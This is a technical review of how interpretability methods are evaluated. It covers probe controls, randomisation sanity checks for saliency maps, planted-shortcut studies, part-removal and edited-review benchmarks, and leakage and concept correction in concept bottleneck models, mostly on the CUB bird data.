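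*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates how to choose such a control. It studies hidden states from a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before an answer. The probes predict whether transferring a state, a technique called patching, will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. On the layers in its main analysis, all 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

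### Properties the task did not need

Control tasks test whether a probe's success reflects information in the network, but not whether the network needs that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed training data that made certain properties useless for the task. Their networks read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One experiment used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. Similarly, one could train a sparrow classifier only on birds with white throats, then probe it for throat colour.

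The researchers then probed these networks using sentences in both tenses. In a network that averages its hidden states over all the words, the probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 for a network trained on the same amount of mixed data. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The accuracies were 78.8 and 79.5 per cent for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5 and 76.1 for the object. The probe's training and test data used different words for each property, so the probe could not simply have memorised them.

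Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors and trained on the full dataset, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even with random vectors, whether training had required the property made little difference. The accuracy for tense was 63.1 per cent after training on past-tense sentences alone and 63.8 per cent after training on mixed ones.

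In a more controlled test, they used strings of the letters *a* and *b* and inserted a *c* into half of them at random. The right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The *c* was irrelevant, but a probe could still detect it from the hidden states well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

These experiments show that a probe can find a property that was useless for training, but they don't show that the network ignores it. A network trained only on the past tense might still change its answer on present-tense input because it never learned how to treat the difference. Testing this would require changing the tense or the hidden state and observing the output. Ravichander and colleagues recommend research on such interventions, and add that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

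### Maps from networks with random weights

An attribution map can look sensible because it outlines the object in a photograph, even if it reveals nothing about the network. To help someone debug a network, a map must change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the last layer and working back towards the input, and comparing the maps before and after.

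The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which computes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they hardly changed as the researchers randomised the network, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network.

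Integrated gradients and multiplying the gradient by the input both gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the researchers took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

An outline can survive because the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values. Suppose two background pixels have the value 0 and two pixels on the bird have the value 1. A trained network has gradients of 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 for these pixels, and a random network has −0.1, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3. After multiplication, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 for the trained network, and 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.3 for the random one. If a map shows only the size of each score, the bird stands out in both cases.

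Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. The gradient maps changed considerably, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Someone looking at that map could easily conclude that the network had learned to recognise digits.

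Researchers have run similar tests on attention by permuting its weights, but the results are disputed. People can also deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions, so a method that passes tests on ordinary networks may still fail on these models.

### Criticism of the randomisation checks

A saliency map that stays the same after the network's weights are randomised may be correct for both networks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to the same pixels as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this made guided backpropagation appear worse than it was.

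They designed tasks on which trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both objects in a random one. The plain gradient also passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

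Yona and Greenfeld support their claim mainly with example maps. These examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the network, but they do not show how reliable the method is in general. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but doubt that this condition is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise can do very well on these checks. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps is the structural similarity index. For small patches A and B from the two maps, one of its factors is

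(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.50. Two patches of unrelated noise, with a covariance of about 0, give 0.005. Low similarity counts as a pass, so noise does better than a method that correctly preserves some structure.

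An attribution map can be correct to keep some of its structure after the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still limit what the network can respond to. If they do not respond to the grass behind a bird, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after randomisation. Many image networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information past the randomised ones. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

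They also compared the checks with a different test, in which they covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured how well each map predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation substantially outperformed both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the earlier order.

| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
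| Random weights, ordinary images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Passed | Outline stayed, signs changed | Failed |
| Random weights, custom tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Passed | Not tested | Passed |
| Covering regions (Binder and colleagues) | Worse than guided backpropagation | Worse than guided backpropagation | Better than the other two |

The ranking of the three methods changes from test to test. Covering regions of an image is not a neutral way to decide between them, because it creates unfamiliar images, just as randomisation creates networks that nobody would use. The original checks can still rule out a method whose map is the same whatever the network has learned, but they can't show which of the remaining methods is most faithful.

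### Planted shortcuts

People often use attributions to find shortcuts, clues that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined whether such methods work when users do not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

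They planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a tag to every training image of a child before puberty. To check that a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many changed to the class that the shortcut had been planted in. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85 per cent changed. A "normal" network had to stay below 10 per cent for every shortcut and class.

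The study tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages maps from noisy copies of an image. It also tested TCAV and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew the shortcut and tested images that contained it, the attribution methods and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

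Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate a user who does not know about it. None of the methods could conclusively detect the shortcut. For attribution maps, this is partly because a faithful map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag. To find the shortcut with a map, a user has to examine an image that contains the tag, and a user who has never thought of hospital tags may not choose such an image.

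TCAV has a similar limitation because someone must first supply examples of the concept, and so does a concept bottleneck with its fixed list.

Attribution methods also highlighted a shortcut in networks that did not rely on it. This is a more direct failure, although the test for whether a network is normal counts only changes in the predicted class. A tag could shift a logit slightly without changing the prediction, and an attribution map might correctly show that small effect.

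The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, results from TCAV, influential training examples or only the predictions, and the researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the shortcut. With a warning, there was evidence that TCAV helped when the shortcut was visible, but no evidence that the other methods did.

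The results support using these methods to check a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and compute the map for the class the shortcut would favour. In the sparrow example, a birdwatcher who suspects that tall grass leads the network to predict Savannah would examine photographs that contain it and compute the attribution for the Savannah logit. Sensible-looking maps from other photographs would be poor evidence that there is no shortcut.

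*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is somewhat more hopeful, concluding that some post-hoc methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without planted shortcuts, but uses a measure that applies to every type of explanation. However, a user usually has only one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with. Results may also differ for other kinds of data. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text, in which the success of an attribution method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

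### Birds with removable parts and edited reviews

Planted shortcuts test whether a method finds one important clue, but a benchmark can also test whether the method ranks several clues correctly. In FunnyBirds, which Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, researchers can remove parts such as beaks, wings and tails from computer-generated birds. Each removal produces a complete image of a bird without that part, which avoids the grey squares that make ordinary occlusion hard to interpret.

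A part's importance can be estimated by removing it from the image and measuring how much the network's output changes. Suppose removing a bird's beak lowers the logit by 3, removing its wings lowers it by 1, and removing its tail has no effect. An explanation that scores the beak 0.2, the wings 0.7 and the tail 0.1 ranks the wings too high. Hesse and colleagues built a benchmark that can compare explanations based on the pixels inside each part with explanations from networks designed to use parts in their computation, since both can give a score for each part. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and reported their different strengths and weaknesses.

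Removing parts one at a time, like occlusion, can miss redundant evidence. The estimated importance therefore correctly describes the effect of removing each part, but it does not fully explain the network.

In 2022, Eldar Abraham and colleagues published CEBaB, a comparable benchmark for text. People edited short restaurant reviews to change what each review said about one aspect of a meal (food, service, atmosphere or noise). The benchmark includes ratings of each aspect and of the whole review, and it tests methods that explain a language model in terms of such concepts.

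Suppose an editor changes a review's praise of the food to criticism, and a model's predicted rating falls by 1.5 stars, from 4.1 to 2.6. An explanation that predicts a fall of 0.5 stars is wrong by one star. Comparing the model's two predictions measures the effect of a recognisable concept, which scores for individual words may not reveal. The result depends on the quality of the editing, because a change in length or tone could also affect the prediction.

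Annotated photographs provide a simpler check for concept bottlenecks. With these, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) found in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the concepts a post-hoc bottleneck treated as most important were often not in the picture.

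## Tests of whether bottleneck concepts mean what their names say

Comparing concept values with the labels on photographs can reveal when a model predicts stripes on a plain chest. But it does not detect leakage, where a value correctly indicates stripes but also carries other information, or show whether the encoder relied on the chest. Researchers have developed tests for both problems. Most use the CUB bird photographs, and the way Koh and colleagues prepared CUB's concept labels affects how the results should be interpreted.

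### Measuring leakage

Suppose that two equally common species, A and B, always have striped chests. The true value of "striped chest" is 1 for every bird, so it reveals nothing about the species. After joint training, however, the encoder outputs 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.7 for every bird of species B. Both values round to 1, so the concept accuracy is 100 per cent. Yet the label predictor

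ℓ_A = 20 × striped chest − 16

gives 2 for species A and −2 for species B, and so identifies every bird from a property that the two species share. A user who sees 0.7 will think the model is fairly sure of the stripes, although in this model 0.7 means species B, and raising it to 1 would change the answer to A.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures of leakage that they credit to Parisini and colleagues. Concept-task leakage compares how much the predicted value ĉ_i and the true value c_i each reveal about the answer y:

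max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information and H(y) is the entropy of y, which is the uncertainty about the answer before anything else is known. In the example, the true value gives 0 bits of information about the species, the predicted value gives 1 bit, and H(y) is 1 bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible score.

Inter-concept leakage makes the same comparison for two concepts:

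max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)))

Suppose both species also always have white throats, which the encoder rates at 0.8 for species A and 0.6 for species B. Anyone who knows one predicted value can then work out the other, although the true values give no information about each other. This leakage is also 1.

Neither formula tests whether a concept's name is correct, so both measures could be 0 even if the names of two concepts had been swapped. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the swap, so both kinds of test are needed.

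### Accurate predictions from poor concepts

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) with showing that soft concept values can carry information about the answer that hard ones cannot. One way to detect this information is to give a model too few concepts for its task. If it still predicts well, the concept values must contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

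In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The predictors given true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks had lower errors, from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts.

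Leakage is a better explanation than finer measurement for ten different concepts giving nearly the same low error. A continuous value could legitimately describe a bone spur more finely than a radiologist's grade does, but that would hardly make the errors so similar. Sequential training gave errors of 0.56 to 0.76 and independent training gave 0.58 to 0.79, both much closer to the results from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

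*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how well random concept directions perform. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks built from them became more accurate as the number of directions grew, approaching the original network's accuracy. Post-hoc and label-free models with named concepts were only slightly better than bottlenecks of the same size with random directions.

### Saliency maps of concepts

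Margeloiu and colleagues also applied attribution methods to the encoder to see which pixels affected each concept. In their example maps for "wing pattern", integrated gradients highlighted the whole bird for both joint and independent models. For "leg color", the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all failed to highlight the leg.

This experiment uses one contested method to judge another. If the maps are right, the encoder relies on the wrong parts of the bird. But the maps could be wrong, since integrated gradients can preserve a bird's outline even when the network's weights are random. Agreement among the three methods is weak evidence that the maps are right, because all three use gradients and may share the same faults. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks.

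The maps from the usual tools give no evidence that "wing pattern" comes from the wing. Showing that it comes from somewhere else requires changing the photograph and measuring the concept value again.

### Hiding the relevant part

A concept is local if its value depends only on the part of the input where the concept appears. A bird's leg colour should be local, but its overall size cannot be. Raman and colleagues (2025) tested locality by masking regions of CUB photographs. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the concept accuracy of two kinds of bottleneck, including concept embedding models, changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one. Jeon and colleagues found that concept scores in label-free models kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the concept's region was removed.

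Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test, blurring the part of the bird that each concept describes. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random region did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, evidently because the blur affected the embeddings behind the probabilities that a user sees.

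Like other forms of occlusion, blurring can miss redundant evidence. If the encoder can infer a striped wing from either the wing or the head, blurring the wing changes the concept's value little, even if the encoder normally uses the wing. The test therefore shows only that the encoder does not need the wing, which is still a problem for a user who looks at the wing to check the value.

### Concept labels shared by a whole species

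Training on CUB's labels encourages an encoder to predict a concept from parts of the bird other than the one the concept names. All photographs of a species share the same labels, so a bird whose legs are hidden in the grass still has a label for leg colour. An encoder that recognises the species can predict all its concepts with 100 per cent accuracy without detecting any of them in the photograph.

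Saralajew and colleagues compared these species-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs, and on about 84 per cent when the annotators were certain. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator reported a concept that the species-level label marks as absent. This can happen when males and females of a species look different, because the majority vote drops the less common appearance. The original annotations also contain errors, since only one crowd worker labelled each photograph. One worker described a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible.

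An encoder whose outputs exactly matched what the annotators saw would thus score about 82 per cent against the species-level labels. The bottlenecks in the audit scored about 95 per cent, which Saralajew and colleagues say is possible only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Likewise, the concept error of about 3 per cent that Koh and colleagues reported shows that the encoder can reproduce the concepts listed for a species, but not that it can detect a curved beak.

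The species may also be easier to learn than the concepts meant to explain it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues) compared the two using average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, and found a median of 2.3 per cent for CUB concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the concept scores came from linear classifiers on a general image network, while the species scores came from the model under examination. Still, if a network can recognise a Savannah sparrow more easily than a striped chest, training on species-level labels encourages it to infer the stripes from the species.

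### An audit of accuracy on CUB

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original concept annotations, without any images, to test how well species can be identified from the concepts alone. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while common bottlenecks exceed 70 per cent. The lower figure is not a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and an image model can recognise degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

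A model's prediction may bypass its concept values. To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the values alone and compared its accuracy with the full model's. With species-level labels, a concept embedding model was 76.9 per cent accurate, compared with 69.7 for the classifier. When they trained the models on the original annotations instead, the gap grew from 7 to 15 points. A classifier that received the embeddings recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the extra information was in the embeddings. For an ordinary joint bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 points with species-level labels and 1.0 with the original annotations.

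The bypass explains only part of the excess, because the concept values also contain far more information than the annotations. Saralajew and colleagues therefore limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained encoders on the species-level concept labels, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| Area available to each concept score | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
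|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting the concept scores to small patches of the photograph removed much of their information about the species, so most of that information had come from elsewhere in the photograph. Joint training restored some of it but made the concept scores less accurate.

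These results do not measure exactly how much of the accuracy is illegitimate. A wing pattern can extend beyond 33 pixels, so restricting a network to small patches also removes some legitimate evidence, and the networks differ in more than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues note that the 42.8 per cent is close to their reference of 37.5. However, the same restricted model reached only 25.2 per cent when they trained it on the original annotations, so the match is loose.

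Even local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. For each concept, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the part the concept describes, within 15 per cent of the diagonal of a box around the bird. With species-level labels, this was true for 80 per cent of head concepts and 18 per cent of body concepts. The head is the best guide to the species, and the species determines all of these labels. With the original annotations, the rates were closer for the head (59 per cent) and body (46 per cent), but only 8 per cent for the tail and 4 per cent for the legs.

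### Concepts learned from other pictures

Post-hoc bottlenecks can avoid species-level labels by taking their concepts from a different collection of pictures, but the choice of collection affects the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with the first collection, but were a plaything and a road with the second. Of the 123 units the researchers named using both collections, 60 received very different names.

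They also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. The vectors separated the concepts well within their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The experiments did not include post-hoc bottlenecks, which use the same kind of vector, and did not show whether a vector from one collection can still detect its concept in another.

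*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether concepts match their names, using artificial pictures with known concepts. Each picture shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the task is to assign it to one of 36 classes. The researchers trained concept detectors from several sources, then attached two label predictors. One learned from the detectors' outputs in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule for converting true concepts to classes. The second predictor can succeed only if the concept values mean what their names say.

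| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Pictures from the task, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
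| Pictures from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was almost perfect every time, because it could adapt to whatever the concept values contained. With detectors trained on abstract patterns, the correct rule gave the right answer only 21 per cent of the time, although those detectors had been 98 per cent accurate on the patterns. A developer can predict this kind of failure by training a classifier to distinguish the concept pictures from the task pictures. In the artificial data, the easier the two sets were to tell apart, the larger the concept errors tended to be, with a correlation above 0.9. The test needs no concept labels for the task.

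Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they mostly cancelled out during training, but mistakes that follow a pattern do not. If an automatic labeller marks "boat" in every picture of water, training will strengthen the connection between water and the boat value, no matter how many examples are used.

Concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text, rarely detected the concepts in these pictures, but marking a concept absent is usually correct because most concepts are absent from any one picture. The correct rule needs the concepts that are present, so with Grounding DINO's output it did barely better than guessing, which would give about 3 per cent. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so geometric shapes on a white background are an unusually hard test for it.

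Automatic labels can also be wrong on natural photographs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's scores for bird parts in CUB photographs with and without the part visible. For a species that has the part, the average score was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was hidden. For a species without the part, the average was 12.73. The scores apparently reflected which parts the species usually has, so a label-free model that learns from such scores will report a tail even when the photograph doesn't show it.

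These errors affect the explanations that users see. Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts in a post-hoc CUB model by how much each contributed to the predicted species, calculated as the concept's value times its weight. According to CUB's labels, the top-ranked concept was present in only 49.3 per cent of test images, and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

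Some of these cases may be less serious than they seem. A negative concept value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so a model can correctly treat the absence of a white throat as evidence for a redstart, but the benchmark counts this as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3 per cent of images. Even so, a user who sees only "white throat" at the top of a list will misunderstand the explanation.

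The concepts were also poorly located. Aysel and colleagues mapped each concept's value across the image and selected the highest-scoring twelfth. For the most important concept, this region contained the centre of the correct body part only 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a randomly placed region of the same size. The map divides the concept's value exactly among the positions in the network's last feature map, which avoids some of the doubts about gradients, but each position's value already depends on much of the photograph.

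### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which round each score to zero or one. This would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in the first example. It works less well when each species has its own fixed list of concepts, because the pattern of zeros and ones then identifies the species. In the audit, rounding the concept scores of an embedding model trained on species-level labels lowered the species accuracy of a linear classifier by only 0.1 percentage points. When the model was trained on the original annotations, rounding lowered accuracy from 52.2 to 38.8 per cent.

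Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise the information that the concepts C retain about the input X. If Z is the hidden state and Y the answer, training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The leakage loss that Moreau and colleagues propose is more specific. It adds the squared difference between the information that the predicted and true concepts reveal about the answer, scaled by H(y), so a concept is penalised for revealing either too much or too little.

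The table gives results for jointly trained models. Impurity measures unwanted information within individual concept values, and lower is better. Impurity scores are not comparable with the task leakage in the last row.

| Change to the model | Data | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary values instead of soft ones | CUB | Impurity 4.69 → 4.31 | 70.8% → 65.0% |
| Information penalty on soft values | CUB | Impurity 4.69 → 2.00 | 70.8% → 72.6% |
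| Leakage loss | News articles with images | Task leakage 0.279 → 0.075 | 98.2% → 98.0% |

Binary values lowered accuracy considerably here and reduced leakage only a little. The information penalty improved both, and it raised species accuracy in all the CUB models that Galliamov and colleagues tested. For independently trained binary models, however, impurity fell by less than the variation between runs, and the penalty sometimes lowered accuracy slightly on a dataset of animal photographs.

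It is also unclear why the penalty works. According to the theory, ordinary bottlenecks should retain more information about the input than penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues found that the standard model retained less, and suggest that it discards useful information while keeping some that leaks. The gains may be real, but they do not confirm the theory behind the method.

Moreau and colleagues also reduced leakage by replacing the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept. When the predictor is too simple, joint training can lower its loss by encoding extra information in the concepts. On the news data, this change lowered task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, and accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent.

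With both changes and a large version of CLIP, the model was 85.3 per cent accurate on 15 CUB species, compared with 72.3 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck, but its task leakage was also higher, at 0.045 compared with 0.025. The model also received written descriptions generated from each bird's concept labels, which would not come with a birdwatcher's photograph.

A leakage loss depends on the labels it treats as true. In the news experiment, those labels were automatic similarity scores, with CLIP scoring the images. If CLIP gives a concept a high score because of the category rather than the picture, the label already contains the unwanted information, and the loss will train the model to keep it.

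## Correcting the concepts of a bottleneck model

Most of the evidence on how much it helps to correct a bottleneck model's concepts comes from simulations without users. A program with access to the true concept values replaces one predicted value with the true one for every test photograph, then records the model's average error. It repeats this until all the values are true. Researchers plot the error or accuracy against the number of corrections and call the result an intervention curve.

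The curve starts at the model's error with no corrections and ends at its error with every concept corrected. The first few points matter most in practice, because few users would check a hundred concepts for one photograph.

### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran this experiment on their knee X-ray and bird models. For the X-rays, they corrected concepts in an order chosen in advance and kept the same for every patient. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only careful studies of people could confirm this.

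The training method changed how much the corrections helped. On X-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any corrections and better than both after all ten. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which corrections supply. In a joint X-ray model that gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, corrections slightly raised the error. On the birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had been the most accurate of the three without them.

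The design of the label predictor also mattered. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor for X-rays with a single weighted sum, the model was about as accurate before corrections, but corrections helped it less. They could not explain why. A weighted sum makes the effect of a correction easy to calculate, but the improvement may still be small.

The bird results probably overstate what a user would gain. The program corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing colour value, and it corrected only parts visible in the photograph. But it took the true values from labels shared by a whole species, and a full set of these labels identifies the species. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier all 112 true labels, and it identified the species correctly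 every time. Each simulated correction therefore gives the model part of the information that identifies the species. A birdwatcher can report only what the photograph shows, and in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, that information identified the species far less often.

### Choosing which concept to correct

Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order, and they note that many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) develops better ways to choose which concepts to correct. In realistic settings, these could reduce the task error to less than a tenth of the baseline's for the same number of corrections. The advantage varied considerably with the granularity of the corrections, for example whether the user corrects single concepts or whole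 groups. Shin and colleagues also warn that common practices could make corrections unreliable or unfair.

Hoffmann and colleagues use a simple policy of correcting the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, because that prediction is the least certain. This can go wrong in the earlier two-concept model, where stripes count for species A and a warm-coloured chest counts against it. Suppose a bird of species A has both properties, but the encoder gives 0.2 for the stripes and 0.6 for the warm colour. The policy selects the colour and sets it to 1, which lowers the probability of species A from 0.38 to 0.25. Correcting the stripes first would have raised it to 0.75. After both corrections the probability is 0.62, in either order. A user with time for only one correction would do better with a policy that also accounts for how much each concept can change the answer.

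### Updating related concepts

A user who corrects the colour of a bird's breast should not also have to correct the colour of its underparts, because the two usually go together. The module that Hoffmann and colleagues add to an existing model makes such updates automatically, using a method from *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). If the user moves the logit of concept i from μ_i to η_i, the expected logit of another concept j becomes

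μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii) × (η_i − μ_i)

where Σ_ji is the covariance of the two logits and Σ_ii is the variance of the first. Concept realignment, which Singhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is another way to pass a correction on to the remaining concepts.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the area under intervention curves on CUB, where 1 means perfect accuracy throughout. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.955, and adding their module for dependencies raised the score to 0.968. Training the module on randomly corrected examples raised it further to 0.970, but took nearly four hours instead of 12 minutes.

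Dependencies between concepts hold only on average, so using one correction to adjust other concepts can introduce a new error. If striped birds seldom have warm-coloured chests, marking the example bird as striped will lower its value for warm colour, which was already too low. A similar effect may explain why Marcou and colleagues found that, on a collection of animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly reduced the accuracy of the concept values before further corrections improved it.

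### Correct values that make the answer worse

Researchers usually blame leakage when setting a concept to its correct value makes the prediction worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a correction overwrites the internal number representing the concept, along with anything else stored in that number. This is why, in the earlier example of two species with striped chests, a user who correctly raised the stripes value from 0.7 to 1 would get the wrong species. Moreau and colleagues give this problem as a reason to reduce leakage.

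Galliamov and colleagues found evidence that fits this view. As they corrected more groups of concepts, the accuracy of ordinary joint models with soft values dipped partway through. With their penalty on extra information, accuracy rose with every group corrected. Models with binary values also became accurate after many corrections, but they started with lower accuracy and improved slowly at first.

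However, a dip does not prove that a model leaks. In the two-concept example, correcting the warm colour reduced the probability of the right species even though neither value carried hidden information. The encoder had underestimated one property that favours species A and another that counts against it, so the two errors partly cancelled out until one was corrected.

### The case for some leakage

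Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model needs some leakage to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, as most real lists are. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the representation keeps all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the model's information about a named concept is in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

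To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures the model's error after every named concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output for input x with the true concepts c written into it. In a hybrid bottleneck, which has both named and unnamed values, the unnamed ones stay as the encoder computed them. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the label predictor then learns to take each concept from the position where the user will write it, because this is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the label predictor learns only from corrected concepts.

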